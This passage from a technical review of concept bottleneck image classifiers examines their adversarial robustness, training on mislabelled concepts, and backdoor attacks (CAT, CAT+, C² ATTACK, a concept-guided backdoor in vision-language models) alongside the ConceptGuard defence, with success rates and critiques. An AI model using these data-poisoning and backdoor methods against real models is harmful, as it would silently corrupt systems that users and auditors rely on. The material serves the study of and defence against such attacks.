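| Concept values, limit 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
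| Concept values, limit 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

The bottleneck was more robust to attacks on the latent vector than to attacks on the concepts. Smoothing raised every figure in the table by 4 to 15 points, but in concept space it also changed some of the models' answers on unattacked pictures.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck filters out some irrelevant variation but gives attackers a new point of entry. The experiment supports the second claim only indirectly, because the attacker changed the concepts inside the generator and not the classifier's own concept scores. Both classifiers received an ordinary picture, and the one with the bottleneck reacted more strongly to changes along named properties, which is partly what it is designed to do.

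The bottleneck's advantage in latent space is also uncertain, because it did slightly worse on the certificates and under random noise. The attack may simply have worked less well on the bottleneck.

The researchers recommend bottlenecks particularly for tasks with similar classes. When they added ten similar classes to RIVAL-10, latent noise of size 0.3 changed 8.0% of the standard network's labels and 6.1% of the bottleneck's. The recommendation depends on this result, which reversed when they replaced the image network, ResNet-50, with DenseNet-161. The same noise then changed 6.7% of the standard network's labels and 10.0% of the bottleneck's. Varying the number of concepts from 18 to 36 gave neither model a consistent advantage.

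Several choices limit how well the findings generalize. The bottleneck was post-hoc, with a frozen image network, so a model trained end to end on concepts might behave differently. On CUB it had only 15 concepts for 200 species, compared with the usual 112. The researchers kept only pictures on which both classifiers gave the same answer, which excludes those that the bottleneck had already caused the model to mislabel. All the pictures came from generators, and Zhang and colleagues say that their tests do not replace standard attacks on pixels.

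### Letting the label survive a wrong concept

In the models so far, a wrong concept score feeds straight into the label. A different way of combining concepts can tolerate some errors. *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) introduced a bottleneck that treats a traffic sign, for example, as a combination of attributes such as blue, circle and left arrow. A neural network gives a probability for each value of each attribute. A probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that stores how often attributes and labels occur together, gives the probability of each label for every combination. The model multiplies the two and adds up the results:

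P(y | x) = Σ_a P(a | x) · P(y | a),

where a runs over all combinations of attribute values.

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) describes how an attack on the concept predictions can change the final label. In its example, a no-entry sign is red and round and has a slash. If an attacker makes the network predict blue, most of the probability moves to "blue, circle, slash". The circuit has no basis for linking that combination to a no-entry sign, so the label may change.

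Their robust version lets each class claim nearby combinations as well. It first lists the combinations that are common for each class and counts in how many attributes those of different classes differ. If the smallest such difference is d, the model can tolerate

r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

wrong attributes, where the brackets mean rounding down. With d = 3, r is 1. Any unused combination that differs in at most r attributes from a class's own combinations then counts towards that class. Error-correcting codes use the same idea to repair a message with a few wrong digits.

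In a made-up example, the network is 95% sure of each of the sign's three attributes. The exact combination then has a probability of 0.86, and the chance that at most one attribute is wrong is 0.99. If an attack cuts the probability of red to 0.10, the probability of the exact combination falls to 0.09. The chance that at most one attribute is wrong falls only to 0.91, so the label is probably safe.

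Chen and Zhao compared the robust version with the original circuit, an ordinary concept bottleneck and a bottleneck that reasons with learned logical rules. On unaltered images, all four were at least 98.5% accurate. One task was to add five handwritten digits, each of which was an attribute. When an attack on one digit could change each pixel by 0.11, the original circuit's accuracy fell below 40%, while the robust version's stayed above 80%. The robust version's lead shrank when the attacker targeted more attributes than r allows.

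Increasing r beyond the value in the formula did not help. With r = 5 in the five-digit task, every combination counted towards every class, so the model no longer used the image and its accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack.

Their theory compares upper limits on how much an attack can change the two models' predictions, assuming that the attribute network meets a formal privacy condition. The original circuit's limit is larger by a factor of half the number of possible combinations, which is 50,000 for five digits. The experiments are better evidence than this comparison, because a larger upper limit does not prove that a model is less robust. Much of the difference also has no practical meaning, since the measure of change can never exceed 1.

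The experiments favoured the method, however, because Chen and Zhao chose classes that were far apart. In the five-digit task they allowed only 10 of the 100,000 possible combinations. In the full set of German traffic signs, some signs differ in a single attribute, so r is 0 and the model cannot tolerate any error. Chen and Zhao had to merge the signs into four broad classes to reach r = 1.

Even then, the robust version was no better than the original circuit, and both lost their lead over the other models as the attacks grew stronger. Attacking one attribute also degraded the predictions of others, because the network had learned associations between them, such as that diamond-shaped signs are white. Adversarial training reduced this spread and both circuits again outperformed the other models, but Chen and Zhao report such training only for the circuits. In Rasheed and colleagues' experiments,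 adversarial training alone reversed the ranking of the models.

The attacks also aimed to make the attributes wrong, not the label. An attacker who knows the method could instead push just enough attributes towards one chosen rival class. Chen and Zhao did not compare their bottlenecks with a standard network, so their results show that how a bottleneck combines its concepts affects robustness, but not that such a bottleneck is safer than a network without one.

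## Wrong and maliciously altered concept labels in training

The attacks in the last two sections change an image after training. A model can also be trained on wrong concept labels, either because annotators made mistakes or because someone with access to the labels altered them on purpose.

### Labels flipped at random

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* measures the effect of accidental labeling errors by flipping each binary concept label in the training data independently with probability γ. Its main model has a linear label predictor f and uses independent training, so both f and the concept predictor g learn from the flipped labels.

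| Labels flipped, CUB | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy with every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

At 40% noise, the model rarely identifies a bird's species correctly, although its concept accuracy has fallen by only 11 percentage points. This loss is very uneven across concepts. The researchers call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy falls by more than the average. For the species they examined most closely, about 23% of the concepts were susceptible. At 40% noise, accuracy was 39.6% on susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest.

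The researchers suspect that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, but ambiguity alone should push the accuracy of a yes-or-no prediction towards 50%, not below it. The susceptible concepts are more likely to be features that the bird has. If g tends to predict "absent" when its prediction is uncertain, it will be right about nearly all the missing features and wrong about many of the present ones. These errors greatly harm species predictions because, for 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in f were all susceptible.

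Random errors matter less when there are many photographs to average over. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species. If 40% of the labels are flipped at random, a feature shared by every bird of a species has about a 10% chance of being marked absent in most of those photographs. AwA2, the set of animal photographs, has about 750 images per kind of animal. Flipping 30% of its labels lowered task accuracy only from 86.5% to 77.1%, but flipping 40% lowered it to 41.9%.

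Corrections at test time cannot fully repair the damage, because they replace g's scores but leave f's weights unchanged. With 40% of the labels flipped, a model with all 112 concepts corrected was less accurate than a model trained on clean labels with no corrections. Models trained on flipped labels also lost more accuracy when the simulated expert made mistakes.

Joint training gives very different results. At 40% noise, the joint model still identified 50.1% of the birds, but its concept accuracy was only 57.3%. On AwA2 it reached 81.7% task accuracy with 57.4% concept accuracy. Leakage lets g pass on information about the species even when it learns very little from the concept labels. Checking only task accuracy on AwA2 would therefore miss that the model's explanations were not much better than random guessing.

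Wrong class labels did much less harm than wrong concept labels. Flipping both kinds lowered accuracy about as much as flipping the concept labels alone. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that bottleneck models tolerated wrong class labels better than an ordinary network when classifying boards of handwritten digits as valid or invalid under a known rule. With 30% of the class labels wrong, a bottleneck model lost about five points of accuracy and the ordinary network about twenty. A bottleneck that applied the known rule instead of a learned f lost no accuracy.

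Real annotators do not make mistakes at random, so *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* also tested errors confined to related concepts, such as wing colours. Accuracy fell much as it had with random errors. In another test, ChatGPT filled in the CUB attributes for each species. Its answers agreed with the human labels only 21.8% of the time, yet a model trained on them identified 68.5% of the birds. Because ChatGPT labelled whole species, its mistakes were the same in every photograph of a species, and the label predictor f could still use them to tell species apart.

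Wrong concept labels do less harm on other datasets. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026), which deals with training across several organisations, flipped 30% of the concept labels in two benchmark problems. Task accuracy stayed within 3.2 points of the result with clean labels, and concept accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points.

### How much the remedies recover

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes two remedies. The first, sharpness-aware minimization, changes the training objective to

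min over w of max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v),

where w stands for the model's weights, v for a small change to them and ρ for the largest change considered. Training then favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, which makes it harder for the model to fit individual wrong labels. With 20% of the labels flipped, species accuracy rose from 50.3% to 54.2%. But it rose even more with no labels flipped, from 74.3% to 79.0%, so the method seems to be a better way to train this model in general and not a specific cure for noise.

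The second remedy is to correct the most uncertain concepts first, a rule that Shin and colleagues had already found effective on CUB. At 20% noise, ten corrections raised accuracy to 62.1% in random order and to 82.0% when the most uncertain concepts came first. Adding sharpness-aware training to the latter raised accuracy to 85.1%. Most of the recovery therefore comes from the expert's corrections, which are always right and target well-chosen concepts. At 40% noise, both remedies with ten corrections reached only 12.4%.

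*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the usual concept loss with one based on preferences. When 40% of the concept labels were flipped, simple bottleneck models trained this way could outperform more complex models trained with the usual loss.

### A backdoor in the concept labels

An attacker who flipped labels at random would soon be caught, because the model would fail its first test. A backdoor is harder to notice. It is a hidden rule that a model learns from doctored training examples and that takes effect only when a certain trigger is present. In the simplest kind, the attacker adds a small white square to some training images and gives them all the same wrong label. The trained model then gives that label to images with the square and works normally on others.

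Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, moved the trigger from the pixels to the concept labels. In their attack, CAT, the trigger is a fixed pattern of values for some of the concepts. The attacker writes this pattern into some training records and changes their class label to a chosen target, without changing the photographs. A model trained on this data should then predict the target whenever the pattern appears in its concept scores. The attacker must be able to read the training data and alter both kinds of label in part of it, but does not need to control the training.

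The pattern covered 20 of 116 concepts on CUB and 17 of 85 on AwA2. CAT+ is a variant that chooses the pattern more carefully. Clean accuracy is measured on unaltered test images. Success is the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is present.

| Records altered | Clean accuracy with CAT+, CUB | Success of CAT, CUB | Success of CAT+, CUB | Clean accuracy with CAT+, AwA2 | Success of CAT, AwA2 | Success of CAT+, AwA2 |
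|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | – | – | 84.7% | – | – |
| 2% | 80.3% | 24.4% | 77.7% | 82.9% | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| 5% | 78.8% | 35.9% | 87.5% | 80.6% | 50.0% | 45.4% |
| 10% | 75.5% | 59.3% | 93.0% | 77.0% | 64.8% | 65.3% |

The 93% on CUB is for a single target species. When the researchers repeated the attack at the 10% rate for 50 target species, CAT+'s success rate ranged from 0.03% to 95.1% and averaged about 34%, only slightly above the 31% for plain CAT.

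They also describe the attack as stealthy. Three computer vision experts who had to pick out 30 altered records from 60 were right between 48% and 52% of the time, no better than guessing. But they were told not to rely on the photographs or the class labels, which a real auditor would compare with the concepts. Counting the photographs per species would be a simpler way to notice the attack. Each species makes up about 0.5% of CUB's training photographs, so giving 2% of the records the same new label makes the target species about five times as common as any other. At 10%, it is about 21 times as common.

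### What would set the trigger off

Lai and colleagues measured the success rates by running g on each image, writing the trigger pattern into the resulting concept scores and passing them to f. An attacker who can edit a running model's concept scores hardly needs a backdoor, because they can enter whatever scores produce the label they want. The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker can supply only an image.

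That image would have to make g produce the whole pattern, which an ordinary photograph is unlikely to do by accident. The attack depends on this, because if many real birds matched the pattern, the model would mislabel them and its clean accuracy would fall. Training on the doctored records doesn't teach g to associate a visual sign with the pattern either, because their photographs have no such sign in common.

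The researchers therefore propose training a second network to alter images so that g outputs the trigger. In their first attempt, 72% of the altered images produced the trigger, and the success of CAT on CUB fell from 59.3% to 53.3%. They say that the altered images still need to look more like the originals. An attacker who can alter images this way could also change the label directly with an ordinary adversarial perturbation, without touching the training data. A backdoor would help the attacker only if it made the change to the image smaller or easier to find, and these results do not show that it does. For now, CAT demonstrates a weakness in f more than a complete attack on a deployed model.

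### ConceptGuard

Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Guarding the Gate*, also proposed a defence, ConceptGuard. It limits how much of the final decision any one concept can affect:

1. Turn the name of each concept into a vector and sort the concepts into m groups with similar names.
2. Train a separate bottleneck model for each group, using all the images and class labels but only that group's concepts.
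3. Let the m models vote on the label.

The guarantee follows from counting votes. Each concept is in only one group, so a trigger of t concepts can corrupt at most t models. A corrupted model can take one vote from the winner and give it to a rival, which shortens the lead by two. If the winning label has N₁ votes and its closest rival N₂, the result is safe as long as

t ≤ (N₁ − N₂) / 2,

with a slightly stricter limit when the rule for ties favours the rival.

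With the four groups used for CUB, even a unanimous vote protects against at most two trigger concepts, but the tested triggers had 20. With the six groups used for AwA2, it protects against at most three, and the triggers had 17. The guarantee therefore does not cover the attacks in the experiments.

The proof also assumes that a model is unaffected if its group contains no trigger concepts. This is doubtful because the attacker has changed class labels too, and all m models train on those. The formula also requires votes from models trained on clean data, which someone with a poisoned dataset does not have.

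The experimental results are better than the guarantee would suggest. With 5% of the records altered, ConceptGuard had these effects:

| Attack | Success without defence | Success with ConceptGuard |
|---|---|---|
| CAT, CUB | 44.7% | 11.6% |
| CAT+, CUB | 89.7% | 17.2% |
| CAT, AwA2 | 48.2% | 13.7% |
| CAT+, AwA2 | 63.8% | 9.2% |

Accuracy did not suffer. Without an attack, the vote was 83.0% accurate on CUB, compared with 81.7% for a single model.

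The defence's effectiveness depends heavily on the number of groups, but with no regular pattern. On AwA2, CAT+ succeeded 5.4% of the time with four groups, 67.5% with five and 9.2% with six, and the result with five was worse than with no defence. A defender cannot use the attack's success rate to choose the best number without knowing the trigger. Protection also weakened when the attacker altered more records. With 10% of CUB records altered, CAT+ still succeeded 34.2% of the time against four groups.

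Splitting the concepts into groups weakens users' corrections as well as triggers. A birdwatcher who corrects concepts in one group can change only one of the four votes.

### Label-free models and a compromised CLIP

A label-free model has no concept annotations to alter, but an attacker could target CLIP or whichever other image-text model scores its concepts.

Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *C² ATTACK*, planted a backdoor in image classifiers built on CLIP. The trigger is a concept that the classifier already recognises in ordinary photographs. In their illustration, the trigger is water, so the classifier labels a duck on water a "boat". The attacker controls the training data and process, and gives the target label to images that strongly show the concept. The attacker doesn't need to alter any images, either in training or afterwards, which avoids the problem that CAT leaves open.

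With 1% of the training images relabelled, the attack succeeded on 100% of the trigger images from CIFAR-10 for each of ten concepts. Clean accuracy fell from 98.1% to between 96.4% and 97.8%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the success rate was between 90.0% and 93.6%. Five existing defences cut the success rate of a visible-patch attack to 3.1% or less on every dataset but left this attack's above 80%.

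One trigger was "airplane", which was also the target class, so success there proves little. Others were "oven" and "air-conditioner", although CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles. The images that scored highest for "oven" must have had something else in common, so a picture of an actual oven might not activate the trigger.

Hu and colleagues attacked classifiers, so applying their result to label-free bottlenecks is an inference. It is most direct for models that use CLIP's image encoder at test time, as LaBo does. If the compromised encoder gives a duck on water the features of a boat, a concept layer built on those features will probably predict a hull and a sail too, and the explanation would then support the wrong label. Where CLIP only supplies training targets, as it can in the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, a backdoor would have to carry over into those targets to affect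 the model. That method's final check on each concept would not catch the backdoor, because the check relies on the same CLIP scores.

In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025), the attacker adds a concept bottleneck layer to a vision-language model during training, manipulates the layer's concept activations to plant a backdoor, and leaves the layer out of the finished model.

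Relying on a shared model also increases the scale of the risk, because a compromised copy of CLIP could affect every bottleneck built on it, whereas altered annotations affect only the models trained on one dataset. ConceptGuard would offer little protection, since its vote depends on some groups of concepts staying clean, and the compromised model would score the concepts in every group.
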